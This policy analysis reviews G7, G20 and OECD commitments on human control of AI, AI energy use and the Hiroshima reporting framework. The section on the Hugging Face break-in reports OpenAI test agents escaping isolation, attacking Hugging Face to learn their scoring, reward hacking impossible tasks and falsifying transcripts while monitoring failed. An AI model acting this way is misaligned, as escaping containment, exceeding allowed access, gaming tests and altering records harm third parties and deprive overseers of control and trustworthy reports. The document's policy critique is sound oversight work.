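Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self replication risk* calls the Code's list of risks a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. That seems too strong. The list also includes bias and breaches of privacy law, and the G7 did not estimate how likely any of the risks was or forbid developers from releasing a model that can copy itself.

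The Code's other provision on containment is that testing "should" take place "in secure environments", in particular before deployment. The G7 didn't explain whether this means keeping out intruders or containing the model. Most readers in 2023 probably thought of intruders, and the detailed security measures under action 6 are about theft and leaks. Even the clause on sharing information about attempts to get around safeguards refers to attempts "by AI actors", meaning people and organisations, so the drafters do not seem to have expected a model to try this.

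### Oversight in the G20, and the texts of 2026

G20 leaders called for "appropriate human oversight" each year from 2023 to 2025. The phrase most naturally means supervision, though a government could also take it to mean approval. The leaders never explained when oversight is appropriate, so a state could satisfy them by passing a law on medical software or by holding a conference.

The texts that G20 ministers adopted in Chapel Hill in 2026 do not include even this phrase. The ministers did call for "human-centric" technology, but technology can serve people well even if no one can stop it.

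France's October 2026 statement as G7 chair mentioned loss of control as a risk, but that does not amount to a commitment to keep a shutdown switch. The table groups the main clauses by the kind of control they concern.

| Clause | Kind of control | Does it cover tests before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's draft, 2017: effective supervision, shutdown, disconnection and repair | Supervision, shutdown, containment | It recommends them, but excludes work inside a secure sandbox |
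| OECD, 2019, and the G20 annex: "capacity for human determination" | Mainly approval | Yes, as part of the lifecycle |
| OECD, 2024: "capacity for human agency and oversight" | Approval and supervision | Yes, as part of the lifecycle |
| OECD, 2024: override, repair and decommissioning | Override and shutdown | Yes, as part of the lifecycle |
| Hiroshima Code, 2023: attention to models that copy themselves | Containment | Yes |
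| Hiroshima Code, 2023: tests in "secure environments" | Containment | Yes, and before release in particular |
| G20 leaders, 2023 to 2025: "appropriate human oversight" | Mainly supervision | Not specified |
| G7 chair's statement, October 2026: behaviour that could lead to loss of control | No specific kind | Ministers discussed measures before release |

### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

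The United States and China, the two most powerful members of the G20, have also discussed human control with each other. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

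Bessent described the agreement in two ways that do not quite match. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later repeated the second version, which is considerably narrower. Shooting down a single drone is a military decision, but few officers would call it a major action. "Involved" is also vague, because a commander who approves a list of targets every morning is involved in whatever happens that afternoon. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

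The Chinese account was broader. It said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China had used the same phrase after the presidents' talks in Washington that September (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The phrase covers civilian as well as military AI, and in principle all four kinds of control, but it is so general that it would be hard to show anyone had broken it.

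Bessent's version is a fairly specific promise about approval in one field, while Beijing's is a general aim for all fields. Neither covers a company losing control of a model during a test. The two governments also differ about what should follow from such statements. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for co-operation on safety, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

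In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). This is their most practical agreement on AI, though it does not mention human control. If the channel works, the United States will have a dedicated way to warn China about an escaped AI agent before G7 members have agreed on how to warn each other.

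Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami. Reaffirming "appropriate human oversight" there should be easy, because the United States and China both accepted those words in 2023 and 2024. Any language about armed forces would be new to the G20's AI texts and would need Russia's consent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and broke into parts of its systems. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR.

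The evidence is good but not complete. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own technical report confirms the main events.

The G7 and OECD commitments did cover this test. They were loose enough, though, that OpenAI could claim to have followed most of them.

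Under the G7's Hiroshima Code, developers should test their models for offensive cyber capabilities, and OpenAI was doing so. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full capabilities. This is sensible, but it made the models more dangerous during the test, so safety depended entirely on the "secure environment" containing them.

A strict reading of those two words would have required OpenAI either to cut the agents off from the internet completely or not to run the test. A lenient reading would have required only reasonable defences, and the company had some. Agents needed to obtain software for some of the work, and OpenAI let them do so through a controlled internal service. The Code gives no basis for choosing between the two readings. The strict one may also be hard to meet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports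 that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent a repeat.

Supervision failed more clearly. The break-in ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. The OECD's "capacity for human agency and oversight" applied, but it does not require anyone to monitor the agents. Monitoring would also have been difficult, because the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly ten a minute. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Useful oversight would have needed automatic monitoring, records that the agents could not alter, and a named person with the authority to act on an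 alarm, but none of the commitments is that specific.

The Code's monitoring provision, action 2, did not help because it concerns systems "after deployment", and the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Action 3 covers significant new releases, so the company never owed a transparency report on the prototype either. A developer can therefore run its most capable model for months, in the least restricted conditions, without either action applying.

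OpenAI had the means to stop the agents. On 27 June, in an earlier round of the same kind of test, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents communicating through a company system. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and strengthened its defences. It resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and the next day agents began breaking out again.

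The OECD's override clause covers whether people can stop a system that "exhibits undesired behaviour", and at OpenAI they could. It does not cover when they should stop it or what they should establish before restarting it, so it does not address this kind of mistake. A more useful commitment would have required a pause after the June alert and a senior person's approval to continue. This would have combined supervision, shutdown and approval, which the existing texts treat separately or not at all.

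Japan's 2017 draft fits the OpenAI case surprisingly well. It advised developers to consider in advance whether monitoring, shutdown and disconnection would be effective, and to test for reward hacking. Many of OpenAI's agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. But the draft exempted secure sandboxes, so the company could have argued that this advice didn't apply, at least until the agents escaped.

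OpenAI did better on sharing information. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day after it noticed the suspicious activity, made the incident public on 21 July and let outside investigators in before the end of the month. This is roughly what the G7 asks for in action 4, which covers incidents at every stage of development. But the Code has no deadline, so a company that waited until the autumn could also have claimed to follow it.

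## What have they promised about AI's energy use and environmental impact?

The G7 has promised to share ways of making AI more efficient, but the G20 has promised almost nothing on the subject. Neither group has agreed a limit on AI's use of electricity or water, or required companies to publish how much they use. The EU has binding rules for data centres and AI models, but it wrote them before the G7 agreed anything specific about AI's energy use.

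### Helping the environment and limiting the damage

AI can help the environment, for example by forecasting wind more accurately so that grid operators can keep fewer gas plants on standby. It also does damage, because data centres consume electricity and water and their chips are made from mined materials. "Sustainable AI" can mean using AI to help the environment or reducing the damage AI does, and a promise to do one doesn't include the other. A company could use electricity from coal to train a climate model, which would be using AI for the environment without limiting its own emissions.

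Many G7 clauses on AI and energy are about finding enough electricity for AI, not reducing its energy use or environmental impact. That electricity may come from a new wind farm or a new gas plant.

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that this would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. This is an increase of roughly 16% a year. Supplying the increase would take the equivalent of nearly 60 one-gigawatt nuclear reactors running continuously. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Both totals include non-AI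 computing, such as email and video.

The table sorts the main commitments by what they would do.

| Text | Use AI to help the environment | Limit AI's own damage | Supply AI with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 and 2024 | Protect nature; "environmental sustainability" added in 2024 | Not stated | No |
| Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Action 9: address the climate crisis | Action 8: manage environmental and climate impacts | No |
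| G7 leaders, Kananaskis, June 2025 | Use AI to save energy | Support more efficient models and data centres | Yes |
| G20 digital ministers' chair's statement, September 2025 | General support for sustainable development | "More sustainable AI" | No |
| G7 Energy and AI Work Plan, October 2025 | Use AI in energy research and on grids | Voluntary measurement, smaller models, reuse of materials | Yes |
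| G20 leaders, Johannesburg, November 2025 | General support for sustainable development | Nothing in the sections on AI and energy | No |
| G7 digital ministers, Paris, May 2026 | Use AI to save resources "in certain use cases" | Voluntary sharing of measurements and practices | Yes |
| G20 ministers, Chapel Hill, September 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | No |

### The OECD principles and the Hiroshima Code

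The OECD added "environmental sustainability" to principle 1.1 in 2024, explaining that the subject had become considerably more important since 2019. But the principle is about the outcomes people should pursue with AI, so a developer could satisfy it by building something useful to conservationists, however much electricity the system used.

The Council of the OECD (2025) dealt with the damage more directly in a separate, revised Recommendation on digital technologies and the environment, adopted on 4 June 2025. In the background notes, the OECD writes that digital transformation can have an environmental footprint "that must be managed". The G7 ministers did not cite this Recommendation in Paris a year later, although it was the OECD text closest to their subject.

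The Hiroshima Code covers both aims but gives AI's own effects much less prominence. Action 9, on the world's greatest challenges, names the climate crisis first among its examples. AI's own effects come up near the end of action 8, on research, where the Code asks developers to manage the risks of their systems, including environmental and climate impacts. The G7 did not ask them to measure those impacts, so a developer could claim to be managing its emissions without knowing what they were.

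### The Energy and AI Work Plan

At Kananaskis in June 2025, the leaders of the G7 (2025) acknowledged that AI adoption would put growing pressure on energy grids and "produce negative externalities". An externality is a cost that falls on outsiders, such as households whose electricity bills rise because a data centre opens nearby. The leaders promised to support more efficient AI models and data centres. They also promised to "power AI now and into the future", but set no condition on where the power came from.

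On 31 October, after meeting in Toronto, the energy ministers of the G7 (2025) finished the workplan their leaders had requested. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine also endorsed it. The ministers "commit to work with industry, domestic stakeholders, and international partners" on a long list of tasks.

The ministers' first task is to secure a reliable and affordable electricity supply for AI data centres, from "a wide range of technologies and sources". In the plan, they express no preference for low-carbon power and do not mention climate change or emissions. They write several times that members should act in line with domestic priorities and international commitments. Under this wording, governments can apply their climate targets if they have them and can otherwise ignore climate change.

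Several other tasks concern using AI in the energy industry, for instance to discover materials, forecast demand or lower bills. Some of this should help the environment, but not all of it. The ministers also want to explore how AI could reduce the burden of regulatory review for "energy and resource projects", a phrase that covers both coal mines and solar farms.

The plan does contain some practical ideas for limiting AI's own consumption:

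- Developers can compress a model, or use a small one built for a single task in place of a large general one.
- Data centres can adjust their demand to suit the grid, for example by pausing a training run during a cold evening. This makes blackouts less likely but does not necessarily save energy, since the training still has to finish.
- Companies can share ways to reuse materials and equipment.
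- Governments can identify voluntary schemes for measuring and reporting the energy and resources that AI models need.

All of these would make AI more efficient without capping its total energy use. If companies halve the energy needed for each answer while people ask three times as many questions, energy use still rises by 50%. It would triple without the efficiency gain, so efficiency is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that AI's environmental impact will shrink.

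### The dispute in Paris

France wanted more when it took over the G7 presidency in 2026, and asked the digital ministers to work on the sector's "resilience and sustainability", including the damage digital technology does to the environment. French officials told reporters on 27 May, two days before the meeting, that the environment was the hardest subject to agree on. The United States would not commit to tackling the sector's environmental impact or discuss regulating "industry players", according to *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech* (Herrero, 2026).

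The disagreement is visible in the result. The G7 ministers replaced "sustainability" with "resource efficiency" in the heading of the relevant section, and did not mention climate change, emissions or water anywhere in it. The Japanese government's published copy contains two stray square brackets, in phrases about reliable and affordable energy. Diplomats use square brackets to mark wording they haven't agreed yet, so members were probably still arguing over these phrases quite late.

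The ministers recognised that digital technologies "consume an increasing amount of natural resources and energy", through supply chains that involve many countries and companies. They also expected AI to put growing pressure on grids "at current energy production levels", a phrase that suggests the remedy is to produce more energy.

The passage on externalities also changed. At Kananaskis, the leaders had written that AI adoption would produce them. In Paris, the ministers attributed them to "shortcomings" in energy supply and efficient resource use, and most of the consequences they listed were problems for the technology sector: less resilience to shocks, slower growth of the AI industry and lost economic opportunities. They were therefore more worried about scarce resources holding back AI than about AI's effect on those resources.

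The ministers called for "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable" energy, a phrase from the Work Plan, but they may not have agreed on what "durable" means. It is the ordinary French word for "sustainable", and Agence Europe, in an article translated from French, quotes the ministers as wanting "sustainable" energy. A French official could read the phrase as an environmental promise, while an American official could take it to mean only that the supply should last.

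The promises are modest. Ministers "will strive to identify and support the scaling of solutions" that reduce externalities and preserve natural resources. This is slightly stronger than the Kananaskis wording, in which leaders would strive only to identify such solutions. Ministers also acknowledged the importance of sharing knowledge voluntarily, including on measurement. They only "note" France's work on the subject, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) uses the same cautious verb.

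Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, admitted that France would have liked to go further but argued that recognition of the issue was itself progress. Her aim had been "to secure recognition that this issue needs to be discussed", which the United States had not accepted when the talks began, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. Agence Europe reports that she told reporters it was "a huge step".

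That is hard to reconcile with the Kananaskis statement, in which the American government accepted references to grid pressure and externalities. Le Hénanff may still have been right about the negotiations. If American officials arrived in 2026 unwilling to repeat what their president had accepted in 2025, France did well to get most of it back. The Paris text also goes beyond Kananaskis in recognizing natural resources and supply chains. But it is weaker on AI's responsibility for the damage, so "huge" is an exaggeration.

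### The G20 texts

The clearest G20 sentence on AI's own environmental footprint comes from South Africa's presidency. According to the chair's statement from the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), digital ministers meeting in Cape Town backed international work on "more sustainable AI" that would do less harm to the environment. The sentence addresses the right problem but gives no one a task, and it appears only in a chair's statement. A day later, the chair of the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025) also called for "sustainable" AI, without mentioning energy.

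The sentence does not appear in the declaration G20 leaders issued in Johannesburg that November. The AI section, "Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development", contains nothing about AI's own footprint. In the energy section, the leaders supported efforts to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 but did not mention data centres. More renewable power would reduce emissions from data centres along with those from other electricity users, so the leaders' support for it may matter more than a vague clause on AI would have.

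The leaders also noted that more than 600 million Africans have no electricity, and later encouraged access to computing power in African countries, but did not discuss where the electricity for the computers would come from. They came closer to discussing AI's hardware in the section on critical minerals, where they expected "rapid digitisation" to help raise demand for these minerals. They also welcomed a voluntary framework that promotes sustainable mining, among other things.

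The 2026 Chapel Hill texts contain no clause on AI's energy use or the environment, but some of their recommendations could still affect both. In the Carolina Principles, G20 ministers support faster permits for pilot projects and the "widespread deployment" of the infrastructure that new technologies need. In their separate statement, they count "overly burdensome permitting processes" among the barriers to trade and investment. Local authorities often use the permitting process to ask how much water a data centre will take, so faster approval could mean less environmental scrutiny, depending on which steps a government cuts.

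### What companies measure, and why the figures are hard to compare

A full account of a model's footprint would have to cover electricity, water and hardware. Training takes a great deal of electricity. Each answer takes very little, but a popular model gives billions of them, so its use can eventually consume more than its training. Many data centres use water for cooling, and many power stations use more of it to generate the electricity. The hardware's footprint includes mining, chip manufacture and electronic waste.

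The Work Plan's task of identifying measurement schemes produced a result within seven months. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists thirteen standards, methods, tools and company reports. Only two of the thirteen are reports by AI companies on their own models, one from Google and one from the French company Mistral, and they cover different things:

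| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Not covered | Covered |
| Use | Covered | Covered, for an answer of 400 tokens (about 300 words) |
| Energy | Reported | Not reported as a separate figure |
| Emissions | Reported | Reported |
| Water | Direct use only | Reported over the life cycle |
| Materials | Not reported | Reported |

These choices can greatly change the answer. In their 2025 reports, Google reported using 0.26 millilitres of water for a typical text prompt, and Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, about 170 times as much. Google left out the water that power stations use, so much of the gap may come from what each company counted, and we can't tell from these two figures which model uses more water.

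Comparable figures are scarce for other reasons too. Most AI companies are not required to publish any, and they may not want competitors to work out the size or cost of their models. The Work Plan repeatedly limits sharing to data that is not commercially sensitive. Many data centres also run AI alongside other work, so operators have to decide how much of their electricity use to attribute to AI. The engineering association IEEE has included a method for this in a measurement standard that the G7 lists.

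Outsiders can fill part of the gap. AI Energy Score, a project whose partners include Hugging Face and Salesforce, compares models fairly by running them on the same tasks and hardware, but it measures only the electricity used to run them. EcoLogits, a set of open-source tools, also estimates water and material use, though not the impact of training. For closed models, such tools must assume the model's size and the computers it runs on.

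The G7 overview is a useful catalogue, but ministers did not choose a method from it or ask companies to use one. At least one entry is also odd, because the resources column for a technical report from the standards body ISO lists accuracy, bias and response times, which are not resources.

ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review of the available methods by the UN's telecommunications agency, describes similar gaps and inconsistencies. It recommends standard metrics, and transparency about energy, water and materials at every stage of a system's life. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an expert dialogue discussed the possibility of international bodies helping to build such tools. The G7 would be a reasonable place to agree on a common method, because its members include the home countries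 of most leading AI companies outside China.

### The binding rules

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report every year. Operators send their electricity use, water use and other figures to a European database under a regulation that the European Commission adopted in March 2024. The Commission publishes totals from the database and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The reports cover whole data centres, so they cannot show how much electricity one model used or how much of the work was AI.

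The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" and give this to the authorities on request. A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing power it used. The requirement appears in a list about how the model was developed, so it seems to concern mainly training. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most powerful, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk".

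This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. But the Act does not limit how much energy a model may use, and the energy documentation does not have to cover water or hardware. Providers do not have to publish this documentation, so the public still cannot compare models.

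Some countries have rules of their own. The G7 (2026) listed several of them in a survey of 32 practices that France published at the Paris meeting:

- France requires data centres to reduce their energy consumption in steps by 2030, 2040 and 2050, or else to reach a minimum level of efficiency.
- France also makes a reduced electricity tax for data centres conditional on efficient use of resources. Le Hénanff had this kind of tax in mind when she said that France had leverage of its own.
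- Italy and Japan require data centres to report their energy use, and Italy also requires them to report water.

The American entries in the survey all come from universities and companies, and none is a government measure. The survey is dated 20 March to 17 April 2025, more than a year before publication, so some entries may be out of date.

Several of these rules use a ratio called power usage effectiveness, a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A centre that needs 130 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of computers has a ratio of 1.3, the maximum the survey mentions for new buildings. The ratio is good at exposing wasteful cooling, but capping it does not limit growth in electricity use, because a centre that doubles both numbers still has a ratio of 1.3.

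None of these binding rules appears to come from a G7 or G20 commitment, and their dates make that unlikely. France issued its decree on energy reduction in 2019. The Commission proposed the data-centre reporting duty in July 2021, as part of a plan to meet the EU's climate target. The European Parliament called for energy rules for large AI models in June 2023, four months before the G7 published the Hiroshima Code and two years before G7 leaders wrote about AI's pressure on grids. The OECD's 2019 principle is older than most of these rules, but it contains no call to measure or reduce AI's energy use.

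The EU is working on further legislation. The G7 survey includes a mandatory rating scheme for data centres and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act with requirements on energy, water and reuse. The G7 presents these as examples that "carry no prescriptive dimension", so members have no duty to copy them.

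## How does the Hiroshima reporting framework work, and what have companies disclosed?

The Hiroshima reporting framework is a questionnaire in which organisations explain how they apply the Hiroshima Code. The OECD publishes their answers but does not check whether they are true. By the end of November 2026 it had published 60 reports, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The reports give a fair picture of the procedures large developers say they follow, but very little evidence of how well those procedures work.

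### The pilot and the launch

In their Trento declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers promised a way to monitor how developers apply the Code, and one of their working groups asked the OECD to design it. The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The participants included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI. None came from France or Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency that year.

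The framework opened on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Thirteen companies had promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them reported by late April, and Amazon followed on 31 October.

### Who can report, and on what

An organisation can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's AI Recommendation. The Indian company Infosys is therefore eligible, but companies based in China are not.

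Organisations can report under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) even if they do not build the most advanced AI. The G7 wrote the Code for organisations that do, but Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that the OECD applies its broad definition of an AI system to the reports. The reporting organisations therefore include a South Korean school and a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees.

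The 2025 version has 39 questions in seven sections. The table is based on the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, with the sample questions shortened.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How do you test whether a system is fit to leave development? |
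| Managing risks and security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How do you limit access to unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency about systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you publish what your systems can and cannot do? |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | How do you share information about incidents? |
| Authenticating content | 2 | 7, 10 | Do you label or watermark AI-generated content? |
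| Safety research | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | What research do you pursue to reduce environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Which of your projects support the UN's development goals? |

The questions cover all 11 actions in the Code but omit the most alarming risks, which the G7 named under action 1: weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The questionnaire asks only how an organisation classifies risks in general. A developer could answer all 39 questions without disclosing whether it had tested its model's ability to help someone make a pathogen. No question asks whether people can shut a system down.

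### What the OECD checks

The organisation fills in an online form and attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD publishes the report in full under the organisation's name. It also lists under a "HAIP Brand" the organisations that commit to the Code and complete the framework, but warns readers that the brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

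The OECD can ask for supporting information that it does not publish, or for an extra report between annual ones. It can also remove an organisation from the brand's page if the organisation misses the annual report, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with what it reported. But the rules do not provide for inspections, so the OECD would probably have to learn of a false statement from a journalist, a rival or the company itself.

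In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it ran sensitive tests in secure environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring. It also described monitoring advanced agents in real time to "track and enforce safe behavior". Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and the company did not notice for days.

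OpenAI's 2025 answers may have been accurate at the time, since the models and tests were different. But readers couldn't have judged from them how much of the company's testing the monitoring covered, or how quickly it would catch a problem.

### How many organisations have reported

Sources give different totals for the first round because reports kept arriving after the April deadline.

| Date | Reports published | What had changed |
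|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | 19 | The first batch |
| September 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital had reported in May |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA had reported |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys had reported, which completed the first round |
| 30 November 2026 | 60 | The OECD had published 35 reports from 2026 |

The OECD web page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* incorrectly describes all 25 first-round reports as the basis of the OECD's 2025 analysis. That analysis covered 20 reports, and the other five did not yet exist.

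### What the OECD found in the first 20 reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, an OECD working paper published in September 2025, compares the 20 reports under the framework's seven headings and draws on feedback from participants. Because it surveys what organisations say about themselves, a finding that most companies follow a practice means only that most report following it.

The organisations assessed risk by combining measurements with expert judgement, and many used AI tools to test other AI systems. Larger companies focused on risks to society as a whole, and smaller ones on risks in their own line of business. Some developers of highly capable models went beyond what the Hiroshima Code requests by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards.

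The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports, found that all participants reported several layers of protection, such as fine-tuned models, secure test environments and real-time monitoring. They were less consistent about disclosing where their training data came from. Companies that sell to the public often published detailed documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses tended to give such information privately to clients.

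The weakest area was authenticating AI-generated content. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, usually through a notice or the design of the product. The OECD (2025) acknowledged in its press release that only some large companies had gone much further, using watermarks or cryptographic signatures. Action 7 of the Code calls for such tools "where technically feasible", a condition the other companies can cite to excuse not using them.

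Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on their approach. This makes it hard to attribute the practices in the reports to the Code. A company may have adopted a procedure because of European law or customer demand, and then described it to the OECD.

### Two answers to the same question

The first question in the questionnaire is how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic and OpenAI both published their answers on 15 April 2025.

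In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers one question about identifying risks with a single sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. Six of its other seven answers about identifying risks also just direct readers to the hub, and the remaining one is "yes".

OpenAI wrote several paragraphs, explaining that it scores each model's dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model that scores "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The company also listed eight kinds of risk, including help with chemical or biological attacks, weak human oversight and unfair treatment of some groups of users.

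OpenAI's answer is much more useful to someone who wants to know where the company would stop. But OpenAI did not explain how it decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which is the hardest part of the decision. It also reported that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined GPT-4o before launch, but it gave their findings only in a linked document.

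Because the pages Anthropic links to may contain more detail than OpenAI's whole report, its short answers do not show that it manages risk badly. But a company can rewrite its website at any time, so a reader in 2026 cannot learn from the report what Anthropic's policy was in April 2025 or tell whether the company has since weakened it.

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is closer to OpenAI's. Google described "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could do severe harm, either through misuse or by deceiving people. Both companies use thresholds but name and define them differently, so the two reports do not show whether a "High" model at OpenAI would also reach one of Google's levels.

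### Why the reports are hard to compare

The most thorough outside study of the framework is by Bogen and colleagues, who worked mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two American research groups. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or avoided the framework. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers don't represent the whole industry. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and people outside these professional circles probably know even less.

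The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third relied heavily on links. These differences in scope make the reports somewhat hard to compare.

Bogen and colleagues also found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. Most did not clearly distinguish procedures they were already using from those they were planning or trying out. Some of the companies under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail, although they had the resources to write more, and referred readers to documents of their own choosing.

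The questions were partly to blame, because many took the form "Does your organisation do this?", which encourages a company to confirm that it has a policy without saying more. Bogen and colleagues suggested asking instead who has the authority to decide in a high-risk situation, and whether the safety team is independent of the people selling the product. They also wanted companies to disclose which parts of a report an outsider had audited, and suggested updating reports after major changes, such as an incident or a jump in capabilities, instead of on a fixed timetable.

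Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. These ties are a reason for some caution about the study's generally favorable view of the framework. If anything, they make its criticisms more convincing, because all three companies had submitted reports.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version on 28 May 2026 in Paris, the day before the G7 digital ministers met there. It had tested the revision with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) described four main changes:

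- Model developers, companies that build applications on models, and companies that only deploy AI each have questions suited to their role.
- The form is simpler and more structured, mainly for the benefit of small and medium-sized firms.
- The questionnaire covers newer technology, including AI agents.
- Organisations can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue and add their own.

The separate questions should make reports easier to compare, because a bank that uses somebody else's model will no longer have to explain how it trains one. Participants in the first round had asked for this. In IT-Online, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, emphasised the easier process for small firms. An easier form will probably attract more small firms. But the number of reports is a poor measure of success, because most of the severe risks in the Code come from a few very large developers.

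The changes do not make the answers more reliable. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, called the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified" that October. It also found that version 2.0 still has no question about which risks a company faces or which risks each safeguard is meant to address.

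That omission can mislead readers. Suppose a developer lists biological weapons among its concerns and outside testing among its safeguards. A reader might assume that biologists had tested the model, when the testers had only looked for offensive language. If the developer had to match each risk with a safeguard on the form, it would have to admit the gap or give a false answer.

### Who has reported since

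On 29 May the OECD published a list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 of the framework. Anthropic was not on the list but still submitted a report. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November. The companies that reported include Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Canadian developer Cohere, and another American report is probably Google's.

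Only about 20 of the organisations on the May list had a 2026 report online by 30 November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged to report but did not have one online. They may still report, because the OECD accepts submissions all year, but it had encouraged them to submit by 1 September.

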